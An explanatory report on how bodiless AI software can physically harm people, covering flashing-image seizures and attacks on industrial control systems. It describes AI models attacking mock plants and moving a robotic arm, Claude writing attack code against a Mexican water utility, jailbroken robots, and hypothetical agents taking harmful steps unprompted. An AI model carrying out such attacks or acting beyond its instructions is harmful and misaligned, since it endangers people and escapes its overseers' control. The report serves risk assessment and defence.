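# How AI software without a body can cause physical harm

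## What is a software-only system, and how can its output reach a human body?

A software-only system is an artificial intelligence (AI) system that outputs only data: text, sound, images, code or network messages. Chatbots are the familiar example. AI agents, which take a series of actions with tools such as a browser, a terminal or a payment account, also qualify because each click or payment leaves the agent as a network message. A software-only system can contribute to an injury only when a machine or a person turns its output into a physical event.

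*Software system safety*, a review for the US space agency NASA, opens with the words "Software itself is not hazardous" and locates the danger at the points where software meets hardware. NASA's *Software Safety Standard* requires analysts to assess software as part of the whole system around it, including the end user. A pump and a person reading a screen can therefore both be parts of the system that act on the software's output.

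A channel is the chain of machines or people through which a software output causes bodily injury. Many channels contain an actuator, a part that turns a signal into physical action, such as a motor, valve, heater or trigger. Others consist only of people.

### What counts as physical harm

Physical harm means death, injury or illness. Distress, financial loss and property damage count only when they lead to one of these. For example, someone whose despair leads to self-injury has been physically harmed, and so has someone who loses her savings to fraud and then goes without insulin.

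Most published definitions are wider. The OECD, an organisation of mainly rich countries, proposed in 2024 to define an AI incident as an event in which an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of several harms. The list, which beSpacific reproduces, includes injury, ill health, disrupted critical infrastructure, violated rights and damaged property. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) counts both damaged property and bodily injury as "physical" harm, but puts damage to public health under societal and cultural harm. A count of incidents under either scheme can therefore include events in which nobody was injured. The taxonomy also has annotators mark each harm as "actual" or "potential", a distinction worth borrowing. A flood that reaches nobody, for example, is potential physical harm.

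### A robot without working motors

ISO (2021), the international standards body, defines a robot as a "programmed actuated mechanism with a degree of autonomy" that moves about, handles things or positions them. The control system is part of the robot, but a control system alone does not meet the definition. (ISO's robot actuators produce motion. The wider sense of the word used here takes in heaters, since heat injures people without anything having to move.)

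Suppose a household robot has its motors removed or its joints bolted. Its cameras, microphones and processor still work, and its software still computes commands for the arm, but the arm can't move. Its only remaining outputs are speech, pictures and data sent over the home network, which a chatbot can also produce. Its software could therefore injure someone only in the ways that a chatbot with sensors could. The robot might still topple onto a child, but the software's output would not have caused the fall.

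This only holds if no output can undo the lock. If a network message can release the brakes, the robot still has its actuators, and the lock is a safeguard on their use. Sensors also matter, because a system with a camera on the medicine cabinet or a microphone in the bedroom has more information to use when it generates advice for the person who lives there, or a message about her to someone else.

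*Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) makes nearly the same distinction between "virtual" AI and AI that perceives and acts in the physical world. It also reports that commercially available robots that run on language models inherit those models' vulnerability to jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model past its safety training. While a jailbroken chatbot produces harmful text, a jailbroken robot could detonate explosives or deliberately run into people.

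### One wrong output in four settings

In a hypothetical chemical plant, valve 2 sends hot caustic liquid to a holding tank, and valve 3 drains it onto a floor where cleaners sometimes work. Someone asks a language model which valve to open. The right answer is valve 2, but the model outputs "open valve 3".

Suppose first that the person asking is a student with a homework exercise. There is no valve within reach. She gets a poor mark.

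Next, suppose the same line appears on a plant operator's screen. The words now affect the caustic only if she acts on them. She may remember where valve 3 drains, or check the drawing, or be tired and trust the screen. Nine government agencies address this situation in CISA and ASD's ACSC's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, guidance that NSA (2025), one of the nine, announced on 3 December. Operational technology means the computers and networks that monitor and control physical processes in plants, grids and waterworks. The agencies worry that a model can make up a plausible but false answer and so misinform the operator. They conclude that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in such plants.

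In the third setting the output goes straight to a controller, the small industrial computer that switches the valve. Controllers do not generally accept English, so an engineer must have written code that turns the model's text into a valid command and given that code a network path to the controller. The agencies' guidance sorts a plant's computers into levels: sensors and actuators at level 0, controllers at level 1, supervisory systems above them, and business networks at levels 4 and 5, where language models typically run. The wrong line therefore has to travel from level 4 or 5 down to level 1. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant network and allow no standing access inward, which would stop the line from reaching the controller. If the path does exist, nobody reads the model's text before the valve opens. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that when AI influences control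 directly, problems can escalate before operators become aware of them.

The fourth setting adds an interlock, a device or rule that blocks a hazardous action until a separate condition holds. Here a sensor keeps valve 3 shut while anyone is in the drain area. The valve stays shut despite the command, provided that the interlock works and does not depend on the software that went wrong.

The model and its error rate are the same in all four settings, but the risk of injury differs. The chance of injury per request is *e* × *s* × *x*, where *e* is the chance of a wrong output, *s* is the share of wrong outputs that open the valve, and *x* is the chance that someone is in the way when it opens. In this invented example, the model is wrong once in 1,000 requests, someone is at the drain one time in ten, the operator carries out one wrong instruction in ten, and the interlock fails one time in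 100.

| Setting | *s* | Chance of injury per request |
|---|---|---|
| Student at home | 0 | none |
| Plant operator | 1/10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Controller | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Controller behind an interlock | 1/100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |

A test of the model alone measures *e*, which stays the same here. *s* is harder to estimate because it concerns only the cases in which the model is already wrong. If the operator and the model rely on the same broken gauge, she will tend to agree with the model in those cases, so her usual record of catching errors does not predict *s*.

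The US military's system safety standard, *MIL-STD-882E* (Smith, 2012), similarly grades software on five levels by how much control it has over an identified hazard. A lower number means more autonomy and calls for more work to assure reliability, according to *Assessing the Software Control Autonomy of System Functions in Safety-Critical Systems* (Tran, Tran and Tran, 2022). The student's chatbot would be at level 5, no safety impact. The bare controller would be at level 1, where no independent safeguard can step in. Adding the interlock moves the software to level 2, or to level 3 if something else must complete the command and the safeguards are redundant. Human involvement alone doesn't determine the level of the operator's screen. It belongs at level 4 if she can ignore the advice without danger, but at level 2 if she must act on it at once to prevent an accident.

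Hackers opened a real valve this way on 7 April 2025, at a dam in Bremanger in western Norway. They got into the digital system that controls the valve remotely, and it stayed open for about four hours, SecurityWeek reported. Water flowed out at 500 litres a second, according to ArcticToday's *Norway spy chief blames Russian hackers for dam sabotage in April*, or about 7 million litres in total. Nobody was hurt, and the water did not endanger the surrounding area. Neither account mentions AI, so the case is good evidence that a network message can be enough to move a large piece of equipment, but not that language models do such things. It also shows the effect of *x*, because a great deal of water moved but nobody was in its way.

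### The six channels

A valve is only one of the routes through which software's output can reach a human body. The table lists six, with the steps between the output and the body.

| Channel | Intermediate steps |
|---|---|
| The device's own screen, speaker and battery | output → device hardware → light, sound or heat → body |
| Machines reached over a network | output → network → controller → actuator → body |
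| Interrupted services | harmful, wrong or missing output → a service stops or slows → treatment, power or warning fails to arrive → body |
| People in command | output → report or recommendation → a commander's decision → order → people or weapons → body |
| The user | output → the user reads or hears it → the user acts, or fails to seek help → the user's own body |
| Other people hired, deceived or assisted | output → message, payment or instructions → another person acts → a victim's body |

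In the fifth row, the user is the person harmed. IBM's *Physical harm risk for AI* describes the simplest case, in which people blindly follow a model's advice and harm themselves. A user who attacks someone else with a chatbot's help belongs in the last row. In the third row, unlike the others, software can cause harm by producing no output. NASA's definition of software safety covers software that helps control a hazard as well as software that contributes to one, and software that helps control a hazard can cause harm by stopping.

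A real event may involve more than one row. For example, an agent could send a forged work order to the operator in the imagined plant, and she could open valve 3 herself in response.

Direct harm is possible only in the first row. Harm is direct when no other person's decision and no separately owned machine comes between the software's output and the injured body. A loudspeaker is strictly an actuator, because it turns a signal into movement, but it is part of the device that runs the software, not a separate machine. Perlo and colleagues hold that virtual AI can cause harm, but not directly in the physical world. That claim could turn out to be false for the first row.

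Other writers use "direct" far more loosely. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) defines direct harms as those that result from the use of AI outputs or from the actions of agents, including self-harm and economic loss. Very Good Science's *Hazard* applies the term to driverless cars and to recommender algorithms that show young people content about suicide. By those standards, nearly everything in the table is direct. The narrow sense is useful because it shows how many other machines and people had to act for the harm to occur. It does not rank the channels by severity or determine blame or legal liability.

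Tracing a complete chain from the software's output to an injury in one case does not show how much difference the software made. The counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the software. Suppose operators at the plant opened the wrong valve on two shifts in 1,000 when they worked from a badly printed manual, but on only one in 1,000 with the model. The model's output may then have been the first step in causing a particular cleaner's burns, even though fewer cleaners are burned than before. The same caution applies to attacks. The hackers at Bremanger apparently managed without AI, so an AI system that helped the next group would be responsible only for whatever it added.

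### Accident, misuse and action that no person asked for

The channels describe the route an output takes, but harmful outputs also differ in how they come about. In an accident, people wanted something harmless and the software malfunctioned or made a mistake. In misuse, a person used the software to cause harm that they wanted or accepted. In the remaining case, a software agent, without malfunctioning, takes a harmful step that nobody asked for while pursuing a goal that somebody set.

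Perlo and colleagues divide harm into malicious and accidental, and list misaligned behaviour under accidents. This grouping has some merit, since nobody intends the harm in either misaligned behaviour or an ordinary error, but the two need different fixes. If a model outputs "open valve 3" because it was given an out-of-date drawing, the right drawing will change the output. But if an agent is told to empty the tank as fast as possible and picks valve 3 because it drains faster, the right drawing will change nothing, because the agent's information was already correct. Asking whether correct information would change the output is a rough test that requires no theory about what the software wants. Some cases will straddle it, such as a vague instruction, which is partly the fault of whoever wrote it.

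Harm through the second channel, machines on a network, can therefore start with the old drawing, the agent in a hurry, or a saboteur who has the model write the command. The same three kinds of cause can act through the other channels. A screen might flash at a dangerous rate because of a programming error, because someone ordered the video to hurt a viewer with epilepsy, or because an agent told to hold people's attention produced the flashing. A hospital's records could be lost through a mistaken deletion, extortion, or an agent clearing disk space for another job. A false warning to a commander might come from a misread sensor, an enemy's forgery, or an agent that left out the doubts because its instructions favored brevity.

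The pattern is the same where people do the physical work. A chatbot can give its user the wrong dose by mistake. The user's abusive partner can set one up to wear her down, or the chatbot can encourage her to stop eating when neither she nor anyone else asked for that. An agent can send a hired courier to collect a leaking drum because it has the wrong address, because a criminal ordered it to, or because it needed the drum moved, although nobody had told it to hire anyone. These cases are hypothetical and show only that the combinations are possible. The evidence on how often each occurs differs a good deal from one channel to the next.

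The origin of an output matters most for safeguards that act on the software or its users. Better data prevents some accidents but doesn't stop a saboteur. Checks on who may use a system can stop a saboteur but don't affect what an agent does for an honest customer. The interlock on valve 3 responds only to whether someone is in the drain area, so it works equally well against accidents, sabotage and agents' actions, as long as no person or agent can switch it off.

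## Can a program injure someone with no other machine or person in between?

Yes, but only in a few ways. A screen emits light, a speaker emits sound and a busy processor gives off heat, so software has a small physical effect even when its device can't move or control anything else. The best documented hazard of the three is light, since flashing images give some people seizures.

### How a flashing image causes a seizure

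People with photosensitive epilepsy may have seizures when they see flashing lights, bold patterns or certain video sequences. *International Guidelines for Photosensitive Epilepsy* (Jordan and Vanderheiden, 2024) explains that flashes stimulate neurons in the visual cortex, the part of the brain that processes sight. If the flashing is regular, the neurons start to fire in sync, and a seizure can begin once enough of them do. A larger flashing area involves more of the cortex. The meaning of the image has no effect. People can't rely on looking away to protect themselves, because they take at least 160 milliseconds to react, and a video at 60 frames per second shows nine frames in that time.

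Jordan and Vanderheiden give the usual estimate that 1 person in 4,000 has the condition. *Seizure triggered by flicker electroretinogram in a patient with no history of epilepsy* cites a lower estimate of about 1 in 10,000 overall, with 1 in 4,000 applying only to ages 5 to 24. By these estimates, a video seen by a million people of all ages would reach about 100 to 250 people at risk. Sensitivity peaks between the ages of 7 and 19 and is more common in girls, according to *Pediatric epilepsy in the screen society* (Gómez-Galán, Marchese and Vetri, 2026). Doctors do not routinely test for the condition, so many people don't know they have it.

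Most patients react to between 10 and 30 flashes a second, though *The human photosensitive epilepsy model for clinical proof‐of‐principle trials* reports that some, particularly untreated patients, react to rates from 2 to 60. Colour matters too. *The gamma response to colour hue in humans* describes an experiment in which flicker between red and blue, or red and green, set off abnormal brain activity far more readily than flicker between blue and green. Deep red light excites only one of the eye's three types of colour receptor, so the other two don't dampen the response.

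A very simple light source can trigger a seizure. *Red‐light flashing pens and seizures in children* (Gasparini, Dainelli and colleagues, 2025) describes two girls, aged 9 and 10, who had seizures caused by a flashing pen popular among children.

### The published limits

Jordan and Vanderheiden compare five sets of limits on flashing images for broadcasting, screens and the web. They come from the UK, Japan, ISO, the United Nations' telecommunications agency and the World Wide Web Consortium, which publishes standards for websites. The details vary, but a sequence of images generally counts as hazardous only if it flashes too often, over too large an area, and with too great a change in either brightness or red.

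| Property | Typical limit |
|---|---|
| Rate | 3 flashes in any one second |
| Area | a quarter of the screen |
| Brightness | a change of 20 candelas per square metre, if the darker image is below 160 |
| Red | a change of 0.2 on a standard colour chart, if either image is a deep red |

For comparison, office workers generally keep their screens below 200 candelas per square metre. The web standard is stricter about area on a large screen because it applies the one-quarter limit to any patch 10 degrees wide in the viewer's field of view. Only ISO and the web standard define deep red. A colour qualifies if R/(R + G + B) is at least 0.8, where R, G and B are the intensities of red, green and blue light on a scale from 0 to 1. For example, full red with 0.3 of green has a ratio of 0.77 and doesn't qualify.

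Jordan and Vanderheiden also report an estimate by Binnie and colleagues of how much protection such limits give. Of the people who would respond to the worst possible flicker on a 60-inch television, the brightness limit alone would leave about 7% at risk, and the area limit alone about 39%. All of the UK's 2001 limits together would leave 0.1% at risk. Binnie and colleagues treated the separate risks as independent, so these figures imply that the rate limit alone would leave about 4% (0.07 × 0.39 × 0.04 ≈ 0.001). But the experiments behind the estimate mostly varied one property at a time, so there is little evidence on whether the risks are independent.

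The limits are also based on a fairly dim screen. A brightness change of 20 candelas on a display with a maximum of 200 becomes a change of 50 on a display with a maximum of 500, so the same file is more dangerous on a bright phone.

### The 1997 Pokémon broadcast

In December 1997 a Japanese television channel showed an episode of the cartoon *Pokémon* in which large areas of the screen alternated between red and blue 12 times a second. Afterwards 685 children went to hospital. The brightness changed by only about 25 candelas per square metre, slightly more than today's limit, but the flash rate was four times today's limit and one of the colours was red. As a result, standards bodies extended their guidelines to cover red flashes.

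The figure of 685 counts hospital visits, not seizures. An official report concluded that more than 10% of all viewers had symptoms, including milder ones such as headache and dizziness. A 1998 study of the broadcast, summarised in *Photo-Dependent Reflex Seizures*, concluded that healthy young people may have a hidden sensitivity that dim, deep red flicker can bring out. According to a figure cited in *Case of convulsive seizure developing during electroretinographic recordings*, flashing light sets off an abnormal brain response in 8.9% of healthy children, although not everyone with that response has seizures.

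Jordan and Vanderheiden report that researchers later examined the home television sets of 13 photosensitive children and found that the sets of those who had seizures during the episode gave off more deep red light. With so few children this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the same signal can be harmless on one device and harmful on another.

### The tweet sent to Kurt Eichenwald

The broadcast was an accident, but in December 2016 someone deliberately used the same mechanism against Kurt Eichenwald, an American journalist who had spoken publicly about his epilepsy. He received a tweet with a strobing GIF and the words "You deserve a seizure for your posts." According to Chambers (2017), in *Cybercrime Roundup*, he had an eight-minute seizure, and for several weeks he had trouble speaking and no feeling in his left hand. Fortune (2017) reported that a Texas grand jury indicted John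 Rivello for assault and listed the tweet, the GIF, an electronic device and his hands as a deadly weapon.

Eichenwald also sued. Rivello argued that he had not committed battery, the civil wrong of harmful or offensive touching, because nothing had touched Eichenwald. Judge James Bredar rejected this argument in May 2018. He considered it physical contact when light from the GIF reached Eichenwald's retina, according to ABA Journal's *Sending a flashing GIF to provoke a seizure can constitute battery*. He compared the light with second-hand smoke, electric shocks and loud noise, which earlier courts had all accepted as battery.

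In *Court Allows “Battery by GIF” Claim to Proceed*, the law professor Eric Goldman wrote that Rivello's act should be punishable but found the court's reasoning awkward. A written message urging someone to cut herself also reaches her eyes as a pattern of light and dark, so the ruling could seem to make any harmful text battery. Bredar's opinion contains a reasonable answer, which is that the strobe would have had the same effect with kind words on it or no words at all, whereas a written message harms only a reader who understands it and acts on it. Injury through conversation is therefore a separate channel from injury by strobe, even though the same screen can deliver both.

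Bredar assumed that Eichenwald's account was true because he was deciding only whether the case could go ahead. Rivello later agreed to pay $100,000, and the court entered final judgment on 10 September 2020, Mealey's (2020) reported. No civil jury weighed the medical evidence. Federal prosecutors had already dropped a cyberstalking charge. In the Texas case, a new indictment reduced the charges to lesser assault offences, apparently because a guilty plea was expected, but the plea was not finalised, according to The Outline.

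Eichenwald was one of several targets. Jordan and Vanderheiden list attacks on the Epilepsy Foundation's online forums in 2008, on its Twitter hashtags in 2019 and on the UK's Epilepsy Society in 2020.

### The UK offence

Section 183 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, nicknamed "Zach's law", has made it an offence in England, Wales and Northern Ireland since 31 January 2024 to send or show flashing images with the intention of harming someone with epilepsy. The maximum sentence is five years in prison. Harm includes alarm and distress as well as seizures, and the offence applies whether the image plays automatically or the victim has to press play. The law is named after an eight-year-old with epilepsy who was raising money for the Epilepsy Society when trolls flooded the charity's profile with flashing images. Zach was unharmed, but other people with epilepsy reported seizures, according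 to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025).

"Sending" includes causing a communication to be sent, so the offence seems to cover a person who told an AI agent to post the images. But it requires a person who intended harm, so probably no one would be guilty of it if the flashing came from a programming error or an agent used it unprompted.

### When software generates the images

People made and distributed the images in both the *Pokémon* and Eichenwald cases. These cases are good evidence that images on a screen can injure someone, but not that an AI system has done so. A chatbot that produces only plain text is unlikely to produce a strobe, but a system that generates video or writes the code for an animated web page could produce one by mistake or on request.

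Broadcasters can check a finished programme frame by frame with analysis software. Jordan and Vanderheiden note that this is harder with video games, because a game generates its images as it runs. AI video that viewers see as soon as the model produces it poses the same difficulty. A filter on the viewer's device avoids this problem. Since 2023, Apple's operating systems have had a setting that dims flashing lights in everything they display. But users have to know they need it, and many photosensitive people learn that only when they have their first seizure.

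### Sound and heat

Hearing damage depends on both loudness and duration. A common guideline for adults allows 80 decibels for 40 hours a week and halves the time for every 3 decibels above that. A program that turned a listener's earphones up to 100 decibels, the usual European ceiling for portable music players, could therefore use up her weekly allowance in about 24 minutes. She would take them out unless she was asleep or too young to manage it. A phone's loudspeaker delivers much less sound to the ear at normal distances. Sound can also provoke seizures in some people, but light is by far the more common trigger, according to *Reflex Epilepsy*.

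Software can heat a device by keeping its processor busy. A warm laptop can burn someone who rests it on bare skin for hours, particularly someone who can't feel the heat. Setting fire to a battery is much harder. A lithium-ion cell catches fire when it gets hot enough for its internal reactions to generate more heat than the cell can shed, usually after overcharging, a short circuit or physical damage. Several protections stand between an ordinary program and that point:

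- The processor slows down as it heats up, and a hardware sensor cuts its power if that fails.
- A charging chip limits the voltage and current that enter the battery.
- A separate circuit in the battery pack disconnects the cells if the voltage, current or temperature leaves its safe range.
- Many packs also contain a fuse or a heat-sensitive switch that no software can reset.

An app or a chatbot normally can't access any of these. The weak point is that some charging and battery chips store their safety limits as numbers in firmware, the chip's built-in software. Someone who could rewrite the firmware could raise those limits, leaving the fuse or switch as the main protection.

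A manufacturing defect can also make a battery catch fire, in a phone or in a robot that has been switched off for a month. The AI does not cause such a fire, just as it does not cause an inert robot to topple over.

### How small this channel is

Whether even the flashing image counts as direct harm depends on whether the user's device is part of the system. Most chatbots run in data centres, and their output reaches the user through her own phone. If the app and the screen are part of the system, there is no other machine between the output and her eyes. If they aren't, only software that runs on the device itself can cause direct harm. The choice makes very little practical difference, because the phone only displays what it receives.

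The people most at risk are those who are photosensitive, especially children and teenagers who have not yet had a seizure, and those who can't take out their earphones or move away from a hot device. It is uncertain how often screens injure any of them. Gómez-Galán and colleagues say there are still no good prospective data on screen exposure and seizure risk in children, and no safety limits for the newest devices.

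How much harm a program can do directly depends much more on hardware and human biology than on how capable the software is. A better model might find photosensitive people more easily or get flashing images past a filter, but it can't make a screen brighter than its maximum or cause a seizure in someone whose brain doesn't respond to flicker. Software can injure most other people only through a more powerful machine or a person who acts on its output.

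## Can software take over machines that can hurt people?

The computer-controlled machines most able to injure someone are in factories, power stations and waterworks. Hackers have taken control of such machines many times and wrecked a few of them. Some attackers now use AI for part of the work, and in one laboratory test AI models broke into a mock factory and moved a robotic arm. However, the attacks described below caused no reported injuries, and there is no public evidence that an AI system moved the machinery in any of them.

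### From the office network to the machine

An attack on a plant typically has five steps:

1. The attackers get into the office network, for example with a stolen password.
2. They find a link from there to the operational technology. Many plants have one because managers want production figures and maintenance firms want to log in from elsewhere.
3. They gain the ability to send commands that the controllers accept.
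4. They choose commands that make the physical process do something harmful.
5. The harm gets past the interlocks and the operators and reaches somebody.

An attack can stall at any of these steps. In February 2020, ransomware (malicious software that locks files until the victim pays) spread from a US gas company's office network to its control network and locked the screens that operators watch. It did not affect the controllers, and the company never lost control of its operations, according to Hammer's *The Password Was Still the Factory Default*, a newsletter article that draws on US agency documents.

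Attackers can also skip steps. In November 2023, attackers reached a controller at a water pumping station near Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, directly from the internet because the controller still had its factory password. They put a message on its screen, and the operators disconnected the controller and ran the station by hand. Hammer adds that intruders got into at least 75 controllers of the same make across the US, including at least 34 at water and wastewater systems.

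The overall chance of an injury is the product of the chances at each step, so help with the least likely step raises it the most. Suppose that one attempt in 10 gets as far as sending commands, that one in 20 of those intruders knows which commands do damage, and that one in 10 damaging attacks hurts somebody. These invented figures give one injury per 2,000 attempts. An AI system that got every attempt into the control network would raise that to one in 200. An AI system that made entry no easier but gave every intruder the engineering knowledge to do damage would raise it to one in 100.

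### Why wrecking a plant takes an engineer

The main obstacle for attackers has usbeen a lack of knowledge about the physical process. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* makes this case with incidents from a review by the security company Kaspersky of roughly forty attacks on industrial organisations in the second quarter of 2026. Most were ordinary breaches of office computer systems, and only a handful reached any machinery.

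One of those few attacks hit an Israeli food producer. The intruder changed the positions of valves in the refrigeration system so that liquid carbon dioxide flooded the compressors and destroyed them. Engineers spent most of a week rebuilding the system. Sending the commands was easy, but the intruder had to know that liquid ruins compressors.

ZionSiphon, malware aimed at Israeli water treatment and desalination plants, was evidently written without such knowledge. It was meant to raise chlorine levels and water pressure, but an error in its check for the right target makes it delete itself, and the function meant to do the damage only adds text to a file. The malware can still copy itself onto USB sticks.

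The best-known successful attack is Stuxnet, malware discovered in 2010. *Critical Infrastructure Under Attack* (Capra, Forbes and colleagues, 2026) recounts how it got into an Iranian uranium enrichment plant on a USB stick and destroyed centrifuges while showing the operators false readings. Its creators had to know what would break a centrifuge and what the operators' screens normally showed.

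Germany's federal office for information security described a second case in its annual report for 2014. Attackers used deceptive emails to get into a steel mill's office network, and from there they got into the production network. Control components failed, the staff could not shut down a blast furnace properly, and the plant suffered massive damage. The agency judged that the attackers knew a lot about computers, industrial controls and steel production. It did not name the mill, and few details have come out since, so the case is weaker evidence than Stuxnet.

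Both attacks broke equipment. Neither is known for injuring anyone, although a furnace out of control could clearly have done so. (Triton, malware that attackers used against the safety controllers of a Saudi petrochemical plant in 2017, came closer to endangering people.)

Attackers can do some harm without engineering skills, for example by switching on a pump. In January 2024, attackers guessed the password to a control screen in Muleshoe, Texas, and a water tank overflowed for 30 to 45 minutes, Hammer reports. But crude interference like this is also the easiest for operators to notice and reverse.

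An attacker needs both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular site. General knowledge, such as what liquid does to a compressor, is in textbooks, and language models have learned a lot from textbooks. Site knowledge, such as which valve feeds which compressor, is in drawings and files that an intruder may be able to copy, and a model can read them much faster than a person can. It's therefore plausible that AI will make this knowledge less scarce. Finding out whether it already has requires tests and the record of real attacks.

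### The UK's simulated industrial network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice attacks. One of its two ranges imitates a company network and takes 32 steps to complete. The other, called "Cooling Tower", imitates an attack on an industrial control system and takes seven.

*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* reports results for seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Each model had a budget of 10 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. With that budget, the average number of steps completed on the company network rose from 1.7 with the oldest model to 9.8 with the newest. Raising the budget to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. The industrial range was much harder, with the most recent models averaging only 1.2 to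 1.4 of its seven steps and no run getting past the third.

In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, also failed to complete the industrial range. AISI warned at the time that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at industrial attacks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed too. Both models got stuck on the ordinary computer steps that come before the control system, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The low scores were therefore weak evidence that models lack industrial knowledge, because the models had hardly reached the part that requires it.

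Within weeks, in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the whole industrial range in three of ten attempts and the company range in six of ten, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* With only ten attempts, the true success rate on the industrial range could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. Even 7% would be a large change from models that never got past step three.

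The attack is easier than a real one in two ways. The model starts with access to the network, so it can skip the first of the five steps. AISI also describes its ranges as small, undefended networks, so nobody is watching for the other four steps.

### Booz Allen's mock factory

The US contractor Booz Allen tested AI models on real equipment in an isolated laboratory in Chantilly, Virginia, as Help Net Security's *Frontier AI cleared every OT attack goal Booz Allen set* reported in October 2026. The mock manufacturing plant had hundreds of devices, including working controllers, a motor drive, sensors, a robotic arm and the supervisory software that operators use to monitor and control a plant. The testers arranged these in layered zones, as in a real factory. They told the models where each part of the network began and ended but gave them no engineering documents.

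The models achieved all eight objectives Booz Allen had set. In the last one, they found the robotic arm, took administrative control of it and moved it. One run got from the outer boundary to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. In another, a model found that a single gateway had open connections to fourteen industrial devices, and noted that it could send them commands while making "the operator screens lie", the same combination Stuxnet's creators had used.

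The models mostly used default passwords and the devices' normal ways of communicating, so a skilled engineer could have done the same thing, but more slowly. One run combined work that used to take several specialists days. Firewalls and other protections slowed the models down or raised alerts, but the models often found another way. One controller at first rejected a command to stop, and a setting on the equipment blocked a remote attempt to start a motor.

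The test required a model to pause for human approval before anything physical happened, so the model that "moved a robotic arm" did so with permission. This precaution is sensible in a laboratory, but a real attacker would leave it out.

Eight out of eight means that the models met each objective at least once. Help Net Security does not give the number of attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated from its report. Moving an arm also takes much less knowledge of a process than ruining a batch of chemicals or a turbine. The test is good evidence about the second and third steps of an attack, but rather weak evidence about the fourth.

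Booz Allen has a commercial interest in the subject, since on 2 September 2026 it announced a product for defending against AI attackers alongside a report on how dangerous they are (Booz Allen, 2026). But it has also published results that suggest limits to what such attackers can do. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports that in the company's separate tests of software flaws, models scored close to the maximum when testers had planted the flaw, but all nine leading models scored zero on a genuine, previously unseen flaw in a large piece of production software. A model that is good at exploiting known weaknesses may be much less useful against a plant that has fixed them.

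### A trial of AI help for people

In AISI's and Booz Allen's tests, the models did the work themselves. AISI also commissioned a trial from the research institute RAND to measure uplift, the increase in what a person can do with AI help. In this trial, reported in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) gave AI tools to about half of the 157 participants, chosen at random. The participants ranged from novices to people with technical skills, and all of them worked through three complete attacks, called attack chains.

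The differences in completion were generally not statistically significant. On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. Almost nobody in either group completed the harder chains. Novices who finished a challenge did so 2.2 times faster with AI, and technical participants 1.4 times faster, but these differences could also be due to chance.

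Guardrails hindered participants somewhat. Half of those with AI access had a model refuse a request, and 40% of that half, or about one in five of everyone with AI access, needed three or more further messages.

The trial suggests that, at the end of 2025, a chatbot did not enable most novices to carry out a whole attack. AI may still help attackers in ways the trial couldn't detect, because when nearly everyone fails a task, only a benefit large enough to turn failure into success shows up in the results. The participants also worked between September 2025 and January 2026 with models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, before AISI had seen any model complete its industrial range. The tasks involved ordinary computers and networks, so the trial did not measure whether AI can explain a refrigeration plant to someone who has never seen one.

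### The Monterrey water utility

In the clearest real case, an unidentified attacker broke into nine Mexican government bodies between December 2025 and February 2026 and stole large amounts of data. One was the water and drainage utility that serves Monterrey. The security company Gambit recovered the attacker's materials, and Dragos, which specialises in industrial systems, analysed more than 350 items from the utility's case.

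According to Dragos' *AI in the Breach*, Claude did most of the technical work. It wrote the main attack program, about 17,000 lines long, and revised it as parts failed. OpenAI's models sorted the stolen data and wrote summaries in Spanish. OpenAI later told Infosecurity Magazine that it had banned the accounts involved (*OpenAI and Anthropic LLMs Used in Critical Infrastructure Cyber-Attack, Warns Dragos*).

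The attacker had shown no interest in industrial equipment. While surveying the utility's office network, Claude found a server that connects that network to the industrial side and rated the server an important target. It then read the manufacturer's documentation, compiled lists of likely passwords and tried them automatically, but none worked. Dragos found no evidence that the attacker got into the control systems, so the attack stalled at the second step.

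Help Net Security considers the identification of the gateway the important part, because it supplied "exactly the ingredient" whose absence had kept such attacks rare. This seems too strong. Recognising a gateway shows an attacker where the industrial equipment is, but not which valve will flood a compressor. Claude helped with the second step at Monterrey, but the scarce knowledge is needed for the fourth.

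Claude still made a small difference. Without it, this attacker would probably have stolen the data and left without noticing the gateway. Dragos concludes that current models give attackers no new industrial capabilities, and reports that its investigations have not found the autonomous attacks that some commentators fear. Dragos sells industrial security services, so it had little commercial reason to play down the danger.

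### The warning about Siemens controllers

On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) issued a joint warning, *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs*. A PLC, or programmable logic controller, is the kind of controller in the imagined chemical plant. The agencies reported that attackers were using AI to write programs that break into these controllers and look like legitimate monitoring tools. The attackers search for controllers that are reachable from the internet and have weak passwords or out-of-date software.

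The agencies believe that the attackers are mostly exploring and practising so they can cause disruption later. The agencies did not name a culprit or describe any damage. They listed injuries to staff among the possible consequences, because someone who controls a PLC may be able to tamper with interlocks and emergency shutdown systems. Some of the targeted PLC models are safety controllers.

This is stronger evidence than a laboratory test that attackers find AI useful against industrial equipment, because it concerns what real attackers are doing. It is weaker evidence of how much AI helps them, because the agencies published no comparison with attackers who work without it. The agencies consider the saving in time and expertise dramatic, but several specialists interviewed in *AI is making critical infrastructure easier to attack* (Sabin, 2026) say more modestly that AI reduces the time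 and knowledge attackers need without fundamentally changing how they get in.

### The attacks on waterworks and power plants

The attacks that disrupted machinery in 2026 have no established link to AI. On 26 and 27 July, hackers struck more than 30 community water systems in Minnesota. In Braham they disabled the computer controls, which shut down the well and the treatment plant until operators restored them. Other towns switched to manual operation. Nine systems in Michigan also reported attacks. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* reports that officials in both states found no effect on public health.

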